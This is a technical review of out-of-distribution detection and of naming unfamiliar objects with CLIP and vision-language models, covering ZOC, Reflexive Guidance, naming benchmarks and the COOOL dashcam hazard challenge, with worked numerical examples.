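# Explaining unfamiliar images and distribution shift in words

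## What is to be explained, and how models connect images with words

A vision model is trained on one collection of images and then used on others. When the new images differ from the training images, its accuracy can fall, and the only warning, if there is one, is usually a number such as a low confidence score or a high anomaly score. An engineer can learn from this number that something is odd, but not what it is. Researchers have therefore tried pairing vision models with models that relate images to text, hoping to get a sentence that describes what is new in an image or what has changed between two sets of images.

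Suppose a company trains a classifier on daylight photographs of traffic to label each vehicle "car", "truck" or "bicycle". One morning a horse-drawn cart passes the camera. No label fits, but the classifier has to output one, and it outputs "car". That night, in fog, it labels an ordinary car "truck".

Both pictures are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning they are unlike the data the company used to train this classifier. The cart is a new kind of object, which makes it a semantic shift. The foggy night is a covariate shift because it changes how things look while the classes stay the same. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines the two shifts in terms of probabilities. Under semantic shift, the labels of the new images had probability zero in the training data. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the images x changes, but P(y|x), the probability of a label y for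 a given image, does not, so a car in fog is still a car. Real shifts often mix the two types, as when a cart comes by at night. The foggy night itself combines two changes of appearance, fog and darkness, which will matter when we discuss causes.

### Novelty relative to a model

An image is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular model's training data. The cart is new to the traffic classifier, which is the monitored model here, meaning the model whose inputs or errors need explaining. The model that writes the description may have been trained on thousands of captioned carts, and the whole approach depends on this difference in training data.

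Vision-language models have also changed what researchers mean by "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, that older work called a test image OOD if it came from a different distribution than the training images. That definition works badly for CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders with very broad training data. Work based on CLIP counts an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user named. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) adopt this convention explicitly in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. So when a CLIP-based detector flags the cart, the flag means "not a car, truck or bicycle". It does not show whether CLIP's training data included carts.

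The same relativity holds for fog. For years the standard test of robustness to changed appearance was ImageNet-C, which adds synthetic noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a web-scraped collection on which developers train CLIP-style models, and easily found pictures with similar defects. A model trained on such data has probably had plenty of fog. To get images that would be new even to web-scale models, they had to build six highly artificial distortions, among them mosaics made of smaller pictures and images cut into bent vertical lines. They then measured how far each test set lies from LAION with the FID, a distance between the feature statistics of two image collections, and got about 40 for ImageNet-C against about 70 for their own set. (The features came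 from a CLIP encoder, so the yardstick is not fully independent of the models under test.)

An object can also be new to both models. The describing model then has no suitable word for it and will probably use the nearest one it has, without signaling the substitution. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, gives an early example of a model struggling with unfamiliar images. CLIP reached only 88% accuracy on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits that the paper treats as truly out of distribution for it. It is even harder to prove that an object is new to a current vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and writes text about them, because most developers of such models do not release the training data, as Lin and colleagues point out.

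A familiar category does not guarantee a good description either. Lin and colleagues gave up looking for unseen categories and instead collected about 40,000 image-category pairs in which an ordinary object is peripheral to the scene or has an unusual form. The ten VLMs they tested did notably worse on these. Tu, Deng and Gedeon compared 83 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*. The CLIP models were more robust on six of ten visual factors, including size, colour and texture, but less robust on unusual poses and on objects only partly in view. A model that describes images might miss a cart half hidden behind a bus, even if its training data included many carts.

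### How CLIP learns to match images and text

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in one common version). OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million images with their accompanying texts, so that matching images and texts would have similar embeddings. The result is a shared image-text representation.

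1. Take a batch of N images with their N captions.
2. Encode all of them, and rescale every embedding to length 1.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, N × N values in all. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For embeddings of length 1 it equals their dot product.
4. For each image, turn its N similarities into shares that add up to 1, and penalise the model according to how small a share the true caption received. Do the same for each caption across the images.
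5. Adjust both encoders a little to reduce the penalty, and go on to the next batch.

The conversion in step 4 is a softmax. With x<sub>i</sub> for the embedding of the i-th image and y<sub>i</sub> for that of its caption, the image-to-text half of the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

and the full loss is the average of this and its text-to-image counterpart. Training can lower it by raising the similarity of true pairs or by lowering that of false ones, hence the name contrastive training. The number τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the softmax favours the largest similarity. CLIP learns it along with everything else, and it ends at 0.01. At that value a lead of just 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies a text's share by about 2.7.

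CLIP can classify images without further training. The user writes one text per label, such as "a photo of a car", and CLIP compares the image with each. The table shows an example for the cart, with invented similarities and τ = 0.01.

| Candidate text | Cosine similarity (invented) | Share, three texts | Share, four texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a car | 0.21 | 70.5% | 0.03% |
| a photo of a truck | 0.20 | 25.9% | 0.01% |
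| a photo of a bicycle | 0.18 | 3.5% | under 0.01% |
| a photo of a horse-drawn cart | 0.29 | not offered | 99.95% |

With three texts, dividing by τ gives 21, 20 and 18. Their exponentials are in the ratio 1 : 0.37 : 0.05, and dividing each by the sum, 1.42, gives the third column. The softmax only compares the listed texts with one another, so CLIP assigns the cart to "car" with a share of 70.5% even though none of the three texts matches it well. Ming and colleagues illustrate the same closed-world problem with a tree that CLIP labels a bird. When the right text is added to the list, it receives nearly the whole share, but someone has to think of adding it.

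### Where the words come from

CLIP scores texts it is given but does not write its own. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* lists this as one of the model's limitations compared with captioning. Any system that uses CLIP to describe unfamiliar images therefore needs another source of text.

The method that takes the least computation is a word list. The system embeds thousands of nouns or phrases and reports those whose embeddings are closest to the image's. It can only choose from the list, so if the list has "wagon" but not "horse-drawn cart", it labels a horse-drawn cart "wagon". A trained decoder is a network that learns to turn an embedding into a sentence. It can combine words freely, but it can also add details that the embedding never contained. A captioner works from the image itself and writes a short description, usually of whatever is most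 prominent.

A VLM accepts a question along with the image. LLaVA, a well-known open example, contains part of CLIP. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP's image encoder first turns the picture into a series of embeddings. A projection then maps these into the space in which a language model represents words, and the language model composes its answer from them and the question. Such a VLM can write "a horse pulling a wooden cart" without having the phrase on any list. But its answer is about the picture, and it has no access to what happened inside the traffic classifier unless someone supplies that information.

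### The modality gap and sparse autoencoders

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two completely separate regions, a separation they called the modality gap. A picture of a cart and the words "horse-drawn cart" therefore land in different places, even though the representation is called "shared". Over 5,000 captioned photographs, the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart, on a sphere where no two points can be more than 2 apart. Ranking texts for one image still works, because all the candidates are in the text region. Passing an image embedding to a decoder trained on text embeddings is riskier, because the decoder's training included no inputs from the image region.

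Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the random starting weights of the two encoders, and argue that contrastive training preserves it. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained both on images of handwritten digits. At low temperature the two sets of embeddings separated almost at once, so the loss alone seems able to create a gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two attempts to narrow the gap after training, which sometimes made the model worse at its tasks.

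A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for reading embeddings. The single numbers in an embedding rarely mean anything alone; one of them may be high for both cellphones and rulers. An SAE rewrites the embedding v as a usually much longer list of features φ(v), most of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation v̂ from that list. In the simplest version training minimises

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\phi(v)\rVert_1$$

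where the first term punishes a poor reconstruction and the second, weighted by λ, pushes most features to zero. The hope is that each remaining feature stands for one thing, so that the cart's embedding breaks up into something like "horse", "wheel" and "road". The names are not part of the output. A person or another model has to supply them, usually by looking at the images that activate a feature most.

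There is decent evidence that the features are more coherent than raw embedding values. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores each feature by how similar its activating images are to one another. In a user study, people chose the more focused of two image sets, and their choices agreed with the score in 79% of cases. There is less reason to trust any single named feature. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) report that none of the metrics they examined, other than those they propose, reliably distinguished a trained SAE from an untrained one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) retrained SAEs from different random starts and found that some features did not reappear, though the missing ones tend to matter little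 individually.

### Measuring whether a warning is any good

A detector gives every image a score and flags those on the wrong side of a threshold. Maximum Concept Matching, the method of Ming and colleagues, uses the largest softmax share as a score for familiarity, with the temperature set to 1. With the invented similarities above, the cart's largest share is 0.338, barely more than an even three-way split. A clear photograph of a car, with similarities of, say, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.19, gets 0.350. The difference is small, but a threshold between the two scores would flag the cart and not the car.

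AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In an invented example, four familiar images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The familiar image scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

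Unlike AUROC, FPR95 uses a fixed threshold. It is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of the familiar images pass. With only four familiar images, all four have to pass, which puts the threshold at 0.4. One unfamiliar image in three also passes, so the detector has an FPR95 of 33%, alongside its AUROC of 0.92.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many unfamiliar images, even in larger tests. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known set, Ming and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.945 and an average FPR95 of 32.6%, meaning that about a third of unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar. With ten known classes, the figures are 0.998 and 0.3%. Both measures treat familiar images as the positive class; a study that reversed the roles would get the same AUROC but usually a different FPR95. Results also depend on which CLIP model is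 used. Tu and colleagues found that the source of the training data affected detection more than its quantity did.

### Detecting, describing and finding a cause

"The classifier failed because of the fog" contains three claims: that the input was unusual, that there was fog in it, and that the fog caused the error.

Showing that a detector recognises unusual inputs requires images already sorted into familiar and unfamiliar, for a stated model and a stated list of known classes. The detector's AUROC and FPR95 can then be calculated on those images. Lin and colleagues describe a recent tendency to treat misclassified images as out-of-distribution (OOD) and correctly classified ones as in-distribution. That may be the more useful target for safety, but classification errors don't show whether an image is unfamiliar, because a classifier can get a car in fog right and one in sunshine wrong.

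Checking whether a description is true of a picture requires human judgments or labels that the describing system did not help make. If CLIP chose the phrase, a high CLIP score is not independent evidence that the phrase is true. A description of how two collections differ should hold more often in one than in the other, which proposer-ranker systems check by scoring candidate descriptions against the images. A true description can still fail to explain what is unfamiliar about an image. For example, "a road with trees" may be true of the cart picture and of half the training set.

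The causal claim requires the most evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the traffic classifier errs on 4% of images from clear days and 30% of those from foggy nights. "Fog" is a true description of the second group, which is a slice, a subset of the data with a shared property, where errors are concentrated. But if the error rate is 28% on clear nights and 6% on foggy days, darkness accounts for nearly all of the increase. Even this comparison only suggests that darkness is the cause, because the night images may come from another road or another camera.

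Better evidence comes from changing one property and leaving the rest alone, for instance by comparing the same street scene with and without added fog. Klotz and colleagues built two sets of synthetic image pairs, each pair differing in only one attribute, to test whether an SAE feature responds to the attribute it supposedly represents. One can also intervene inside a model. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that setting a single SAE feature in LLaVA's image encoder to a chosen value inserts the corresponding concept into LLaVA's answers or suppresses it. Because the traffic classifier is a different network, this result would not show that it relies on anything similar.

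The same point applies to the cart. If the classifier still outputs "car" with the same confidence after the horse is edited out of the picture, then "a horse" correctly described what was new in the image but did not explain the output. The wheels or the road may have caused it.

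## Naming an unfamiliar object in a single image

CLIP recognised the horse-drawn cart once someone had added the right phrase to its list of labels. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents ZOC, a system that adds its own new set of labels for each image. ZOC uses these labels to flag images that belong to none of the known classes, but they are also an early attempt to name objects that aren't on any list of labels provided by people.

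### How ZOC generates the missing labels

The user gives ZOC the names of the known classes but no example images. ZOC combines an unchanged CLIP with a text decoder, which is a 24-layer language network. Esmaeilpour and colleagues trained the decoder on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, to predict each word of a caption from the previous words and CLIP's image features. Because the decoder learned from image features and not text embeddings, the modality gap is not a problem here.

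For a new image, ZOC works as follows.

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into features, and the decoder writes a description from them, word by word.
2. At each position in the description, ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words instead of only the best one. Together these words are the candidate labels.
3. ZOC puts every known label and every candidate into the sentence "This is a photo of a ...", and CLIP compares each sentence with the image.
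4. A softmax over the combined list gives each label its share.
5. The total share of the candidates is the score. A high score means that the image is probably unfamiliar.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues keep many candidate words because the single best caption has too little variety, and a more varied set makes the score more reliable. A ten-word description yields up to 350 candidates before duplicates are removed, and many of the candidates are useless.

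With 𝒴<sub>s</sub> for the set of known labels and P(y|x) for the share of label y given image x, the score is

$$S(x)=1-\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}_s}P(y\mid x)$$

The table works this out for the cart, with invented similarities, a temperature of 0.01 and only three candidates.

| Label | Source | Cosine similarity (invented) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | known | 0.21 | 1.3% |
| truck | known | 0.20 | 0.5% |
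| bicycle | known | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| horse | decoder | 0.25 | 70.8% |
| wagon | decoder | 0.24 | 26.1% |
| road | decoder | 0.21 | 1.3% |

Together, the known labels have about 1.8% of the probability, so S is 0.982. For a clear photograph of a car, suppose the known labels score 0.28, 0.22 and 0.19, and the decoder offers "vehicle" at 0.25, "road" at 0.22 and "window" at 0.18. Then "car" has nearly all the probability, and S is 0.05. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.982 flags the cart but not the car.

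ZOC can flag an unfamiliar object even when the correct word is not among the candidates. In one of Esmaeilpour and colleagues' examples, the picture shows a boat and the known classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog. The decoder never produced "boat", but its other words fitted the picture better than the six known labels, so ZOC correctly flagged the picture as outside the known classes.

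The paper tests ZOC on five benchmarks of very small images. CIFAR10 was split into six known and four unknown classes, CIFAR100 into 20 and 80, and TinyImageNet into 20 and 180. The other two benchmarks used four non-animal classes as known and 10 or 50 animal classes as unknown. ZOC's average AUROC was 0.910, with a low of 0.821 on CIFAR100. The best older detector that did not use CLIP averaged 0.870. A classifier that started from CLIP's weights and was trained further on labelled images of the known classes averaged 0.899 and beat ZOC on CIFAR100, so the paper's claim of a large margin over all baselines is too generous. ZOC's slightly higher average was still notable in 2021 because it used no labelled images of the known classes.

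ZOC's misses were mostly unknown objects that resemble something on the list. Tractors and koalas often got low scores because CLIP matched tractors with "school bus" or "go-kart" and koalas with "orangutan" or "German shepherd". Esmaeilpour and colleagues scored only the flags and did not count how often the decoder produced the right name.

### What the generated words add to detection

A detector can do without generated words entirely. The Maximum Concept Matching score of Ming and colleagues depends only on the known labels. With s<sub>y</sub> for the cosine similarity between the image and label y, it is

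$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_{y\in\mathcal{Y}_s}\frac{\exp(s_y/\tau)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}_s}\exp(s_{y'}/\tau)}$$

with τ set to 1. An image that scores above the threshold gets the closest known label. One that scores below it gets a flag and no name. The method relies on a regularity that Ming and colleagues observed in CLIP: an unfamiliar image tends to be about equally similar to all the known labels, so none of them wins a large share. Assuming this regularity, they proved that at a high enough temperature the softmax lets through no more unfamiliar images than the raw similarities would. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known set, the average AUROC was 0.915.

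Esmaeilpour and colleagues made the most direct test of whether the generated words help. As a baseline, they used CLIP's largest softmax share over the known labels as a score. This is the same formula as Maximum Concept Matching, though apparently with CLIP's own temperature instead of 1. The baseline averaged 0.873, while ZOC, which uses the generated words, averaged 0.910 and was ahead on all five benchmarks. On those small images, the generated words added nearly four points.

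More recent figures suggest a smaller benefit. In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a VLM to invent labels for objects that might appear. For objects that resemble a known class, they show the VLM a typical photograph of each known class and ask for similar but different classes. For more remote objects, a language model drafts a label, an image generator draws it, and the VLM proposes a final label from the drawing. In tests where the known classes were types of bird, car, food or pet and the unfamiliar images were mostly of unrelated things, this method had an average AUROC of 0.9956, compared with 0.9864 for Maximum Concept Matching. But MaxLogit, a standard baseline that takes the largest raw score for a known label and needs no invented labels, reached 0.9954. On an easy benchmark like this, using a better score over the known labels helps about as much as generating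 new labels.

This method also takes its labels from the known classes and from generated drawings, not from the picture under test, so they can describe that picture only by luck.

### Reflexive Guidance

Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Reflexive Guidance*, use a VLM for the whole task. In their basic prompt, they list 200 ImageNet classes plus the option "none of these classes", and ask the model to write a confidence for each. After a softmax, the highest confidence for a known class measures how familiar the image is.

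With this prompt, the models tended to choose a class from the list even when none was correct. InternVL2-26B, an open model, assigned only 27% of the unfamiliar images to "none of these classes". Kim and colleagues suspect that training on matching image-text pairs biases such models towards agreeing with whatever text they receive, or that later alignment training makes them stick to the prompt.

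Reflexive Guidance first has the VLM look at the image and suggest 20 classes that look similar to it and 20 that do not. It then gives the VLM the original prompt with these 40 suggestions added to the list as extra non-target classes. The VLM can then match an unfamiliar object to a better-fitting suggestion instead of the nearest known class. The share of unfamiliar images that InternVL2-26B placed outside the known classes rose from 27% to 89%.

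The table gives the overall results before and after. FPR90 works like FPR95, but with a threshold that passes 90% of the familiar images.

| Model | AUROC | FPR90 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 0.631 → 0.932 | 73.1% → 10.2% | 73.1% → 10.3% |
| InternVL2-76B | 0.753 → 0.906 | 44.5% → 8.9% | 44.5% → 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.899 → 0.946 | 15.6% → 4.0% | 19.3% → 25.7% |

A control experiment shows that the image matters. When GPT-4o proposed the extra classes from the names of the known classes alone, InternVL2-26B's AUROC rose only to 0.659. This is stronger evidence that generated words help than anything in the CLIP-based work. The gains were largest for unfamiliar objects that resemble known ones, which are the hardest to detect.

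However, the before-and-after figures do not cover exactly the same images, because Kim and colleagues counted only answers in the required format. The share of answers in that format rose from 61% to 86% for InternVL2-26B and fell from 88% to 80% for GPT-4o. They also ran this test on only 5% of the benchmark to save costs.

The two larger models got worse on FPR95. Kim and colleagues trace this to a small group of familiar images with doubtful labels, such as a photograph of several objects whose official label names only one. The model produces a better name for what is in the picture, gives it high confidence, and so treats a familiar image as unfamiliar. They blame the labels rather than the method. That seems fair as a judgment of the models, but an operator who has to let 95% of familiar images through will still miss more unfamiliar ones.

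They did not score the names either, and report only examples. In one, a model first called a doughnut a bagel and then, with the added suggestions, called it a "chocolate dipped donut".

### Why a good detector can be bad at naming

In the cart example, if the decoder produced "sleigh" at 0.25 and "zebra" at 0.22 instead of "horse" and "wagon", S would be 0.976 instead of 0.982. Any word closer to the image than the known labels takes share away from them, whether or not the word is correct. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a system could call every cart a sleigh and still have an AUROC near 1.

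A correct word from the decoder can also cause an error. In one case reported by Esmaeilpour and colleagues, the image showed an espresso, and "espresso" was a known label. The decoder produced "coffee", which was correct but less specific, and that word received so much of the probability that ZOC flagged a familiar image as unfamiliar.

VLMs make the same kind of mistake in full sentences. Kim and colleagues asked two models to explain their answers to the basic prompt. InternVL2-26B identified a caracal, a wild cat that was not on the list, and correctly chose "none of these classes". It also correctly described a picture of a person bending over a bucket, but wrongly chose "none of these classes" with a confidence of 100, although "bucket" was on the list. It correctly described a spider, which was not on the list, but wrongly chose "spider web" with a confidence of 99.99.

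A useful evaluation therefore needs to report at least how well the system flags unfamiliar images and how often it names the flagged images correctly. For example, a hypothetical system that flags 90 of 100 unfamiliar objects and names 45 of those correctly has a detection rate of 90% and a naming accuracy of 50%. An engineer would get a warning with the correct name for 45 of the 100 objects, which AUROC does not show.

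### Direct tests of naming

Other research scores the names a model produces, without testing detection. *Vocabulary-free Image Classification* (Conti, Fini and colleagues, 2023) defines the task of assigning an image to a class without a list of classes. Its method, CaSED, needs no training. It searches a large database for captions close to the image in CLIP's embedding space, extracts candidate categories from them, and picks the candidate that best matches the image and the retrieved captions.

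Conti and colleagues acknowledge CaSED's limits. It can only find a class that occurs in its database, so it does worse on rare classes. It may also choose the wrong level of detail. Some of its errors are scoring errors. For example, "cassowary" and "Casuarius" name the same bird, but a strict string comparison counts one of them as wrong.

*Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (2024) also removes the database. Its decoder turns a CLIP image embedding directly into a noun. Unlike ZOC's decoder, it was trained without images, so the modality gap is a risk.

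Current VLMs name an object by answering a question about the picture. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open World Image Classifiers* (Conti et al., 2025) tested 13 of them on ten datasets, ranging from ordinary objects to fine distinctions between similar classes. The VLMs named objects better than CaSED did, but worse than CLIP did when it was given the correct list of classes. The two main kinds of error were names at the wrong level of detail and confusion between closely related classes. Better prompts and step-by-step reasoning reduced both.

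Free answers are hard to grade. A program that checks whether the answer contains the true label will mark "wagon" wrong for a cart. A program can also measure how close the answer and the label are in a text embedding space, which is one of the methods Conti and colleagues used, according to Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026). That gives partial credit for "wagon", but probably also for a real mistake such as "millipede" for a centipede.

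In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel and colleagues also used embeddings, but to replace each free answer with the closest class on the ImageNet list, which they then marked right or wrong. They got the following results on 31,250 images with corrected labels.

| Model | Free answer | Choice from a list | Choice from a list, stray answers mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV | 70.6% | 52.8% | 62.8% |
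| InternVL3.5 | 68.2% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.7% | 71.4% | – |

Kisel and colleagues found that half of the models they evaluated scored higher when answering freely than when choosing from a list. Part of this difference comes from the scoring method. Models sometimes reply with a name that is not on the list they were given, and a strict scoring program marks it wrong. Mapping such answers to the closest class raised LLaVA-OV's score by ten points. The quality of the official labels matters about as much. With ImageNet's original labels, Qwen3-VL's free answers scored only 68.7%.

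These figures are encouraging for naming in general, but they come from ImageNet classes, which are fairly familiar. The mapping also makes it hard to see when a name is too general. If a model calls an espresso "coffee" and the closest class is "espresso", the answer counts as fully correct, even though a user who needed the more specific name would not have learned it. Qwen3-VL's free answers were right on only 37.9% of the 1,894 images that Kisel and colleagues treat as challenging.

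A model's confidence is a poor indicator of which names are wrong. In Kim and colleagues' tests, where models chose from a list, most of the open models gave confidences close to 0 or 100. GPT-4o gave more intermediate values, but it still labelled a bird that was not on the list "lorikeet" with a confidence of 94.7. The tests do not measure how often a model invents a name when it is free to describe what it sees.

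Labelled examples in the prompt may help a model name an unfamiliar object. Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers*, found that models struggle with open-ended classification when those examples are imperfect. In their method, the model labels the examples itself and repeatedly revises each label, using the other examples as context.

OODBench tests an easier task than naming, because the question includes the object's name. Lin and colleagues ask whether a picture contains a given category, and also ask the negated question, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. Their hard set consists of the image-category pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 both scored as poor matches, even though the object is in the picture. GPT-4o's accuracy was 92.0% on ordinary pairs and 65.1% on hard ones. When asked whether an object was present, LLaVA-NeXT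 recognised 84% of the objects in the ordinary set but only 41% in the hard set.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set from 63.5% to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs from 92.0% to 78.1%. Several of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The results still matter for naming, because a model that overlooks a cart when asked about carts is unlikely to mention one unprompted.

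### Objects that are new to the describing model as well

All of these benchmarks use established categories, most of which have common English names. They measure what happens when an object is missing from the list of known classes, but give little evidence about objects that are also new to the model writing the description. Researchers can hardly assemble a test set of such objects without access to that model's training data.

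If the right category is missing from its database, CaSED has to return another one. ZOC's decoder can only produce words it has learned, and Esmaeilpour and colleagues attribute its use of "coffee" instead of "espresso" to the limited vocabulary of COCO's captions. For an unfamiliar object, Reflexive Guidance would presumably suggest categories that look similar. These might be enough to flag the object, since the word "boat" was not needed to flag the boat, but the name would be wrong.

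A VLM can also describe an object's parts, its shape and what it resembles. Someone who has never heard of a horse-drawn cart can still report a wooden platform on two wheels with an animal in front, and for a traffic engineer that may be as useful as the name. VLMs sometimes answer this way. GPT-4o wrote that one picture showed a "millipede-like structure". The picture showed a centipede, which was on the list, so the comparison was reasonable, but GPT-4o was wrong to reject the listed classes.

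To score such an answer, a judge would have to check each claim against the picture rather than compare the answer with a class label. The judge would check whether there are two wheels, whether the platform is wooden, and whether the animal is attached to it. The OODBench results give some reason to expect errors here too.

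## Naming unexpected hazards in driving video

Most naming tests described so far use photographs in which the object is easy to see. Dashcam video is harder because the object may be distant or blurred. It also shares the frame with ordinary traffic, so a system has to decide which object is the hazard as well as name it.

*COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 200 dashcam videos. Its name stands for "Challenge Of Out-Of-Label", meaning hazards outside the classes that driving datasets usually label. The hazards in the videos include kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke, as well as cars and pedestrians. University and high-school students annotated the videos, supervised by graduate students and professors. They drew a rectangular bounding box around each object of interest in every frame and gave each object an ID to track it through the video. Most frames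 contain between one and five potential hazards, and there are usually three when the driver reacts.

A system receives the videos and the boxes but no other labels. It must determine when the driver starts to react, identify which boxes contain hazards, and name each hazard. The organisers supply the boxes, so the system does not have to find the objects itself, although it would have to in a car.

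### How COOOL scores a name

The reaction score is the share of frames with the correct yes-or-no answer. For naming, each frame gets the score

$$\frac{\text{correct names}}{\max(\text{true hazards},\ \text{names given})}$$

and a name counts as correct if the hazard's class label occurs anywhere in the description. If a frame has one hazard and the system names three objects, one of them correctly, the frame scores 1/3. The object score uses the same ratio with boxes instead of names. The overall score is the mean of the three.

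The ratio penalises a system for naming too many objects, but not for including wrong words in a name. Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024), in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, show an object that a VLM described as "Large bush obstructs road ahead." When they asked for class names, it gave "Vehicle bush animal obstacle hazard". If the label is "bush", both answers get full marks, although the second also contains "vehicle" and "animal". A correct synonym, however, can score zero.

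Only the first 35 characters of a description count in the competition. In *Addressing Out-of-Label Hazard Detection in Dashcam Videos*, Duong and Gomez-Krämer (2025) explain how they adapted their winning entry to this rule. Several captioning models described each crop of an object, and each word earned points in proportion to the crop's area. Nouns earned extra points, as did words for objects that do not belong on a street, such as animals. The answer was a list of the highest-scoring words that fit into 35 characters. Duong and Gomez-Krämer admit that such a list may be harder for people to read.

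Their overall score was 0.573. They give no separate score for naming, but subtracting the other two tasks' contributions leaves about 0.30, compared with about 0.14 when they used only one captioning model, BLIP-2. On the 8% of the data behind the public leaderboard, the same subtraction gives about 0.67. The large drop on the remaining data suggests that the good public result was partly due to the small sample or to tuning on it.

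### A zero-shot entry, step by step

Picek and colleagues placed second of 32 teams with a zero-shot system, which uses existing models without training them for the task. It names an object as follows.

1. From all the frames in which the object appears, take the five crops with the largest bounding boxes. Make each crop square to avoid distortion.
2. Give each crop to Molmo-7B, an open VLM, and ask for the five most likely class names. The prompt mentions traffic and unusual hazards such as animals on the road. A separate prompt asks for a caption of at most six words and 30 characters.
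3. Pool the words from the five answers, about 25 in total.
4. Sort the words by frequency. In a tie, the word that appeared first goes first.
5. Join the first five words to make the final description.

Suppose the object is the horse-drawn cart and Molmo gives these invented answers to the request for class names.

| Crop | Class names |
|---|---|
| 1 | cart, horse, wagon, vehicle, animal |
| 2 | horse, cart, carriage, animal, vehicle |
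| 3 | horse, donkey, cart, animal, wagon |
| 4 | car, truck, vehicle, cart, van |
| 5 | horse, cow, animal, cart, vehicle |

"Cart" occurs five times, "horse", "vehicle" and "animal" occur four times each, and "wagon" occurs twice. Pooling removes "donkey", "cow" and "truck", which occur only once each, so the final description is "cart horse vehicle animal wagon". This counts as correct if the label is "cart" or "horse", but not if it is "horse-drawn cart".

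Picek and colleagues chose the hazards by running every object through an image classifier and keeping whatever it did not label as normal traffic. They counted the labels "tank" and "cloud" as normal traffic because the classifier often gave them to vehicles that were small or hard to see. They also removed objects that barely moved. To detect the driver's reaction, they looked for sudden changes in the motion of the whole picture and in the total area of the boxes around objects.

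The table compares their submitted scores with the organisers' baseline on the 92% of the data used for the final ranking.

| Task | Baseline | Picek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's reaction | 0.584 | 0.821 |
| Hazardous object | 0.221 | 0.570 |
| Hazard's name | 0.009 | 0.162 |

Naming was weak despite the average score of 0.518. The reaction score is also less impressive than it looks, since answering "yes" for every frame gives 0.688. When Picek and colleagues used the short captions instead of the class names, the naming score fell to 0.069. The drop may be due more to the scoring than to the model, because a list of five class names has more chances to include the label than a short caption does.

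VLMs named around 70% of objects correctly in the ImageNet tests by Kisel and colleagues. Those tests were scored differently, and a COOOL naming score also drops when the system picks the wrong objects, but the gap between the scores is wide enough to suggest that good results on photographs do not carry over to dashcam video.

### From a description back to a box

The challenge entries start with boxes and then name what is inside them. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with descriptions and uses CLIP to match them to boxes.

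1. OmniVLM, a small VLM, lists the hazards in each of 25 evenly spaced frames. GPT-4o-mini combines the lists and ranks the hazards by danger.
2. ViLA, another VLM, answers the question "What objects are on the road" 20 times for the whole video. GPT-4o-mini picks the best of the 20 lists.
3. GPT-4o-mini keeps the objects that appear in both results, then selects the anomalies among them, such as animals, pedestrians and debris.
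4. CLIP compares every sufficiently large crop with the descriptions of the objects kept in step 3. For each crop, the descriptions in the top tenth of similarity scores count as matches. A crop that matches an anomaly marks the location of a hazard.

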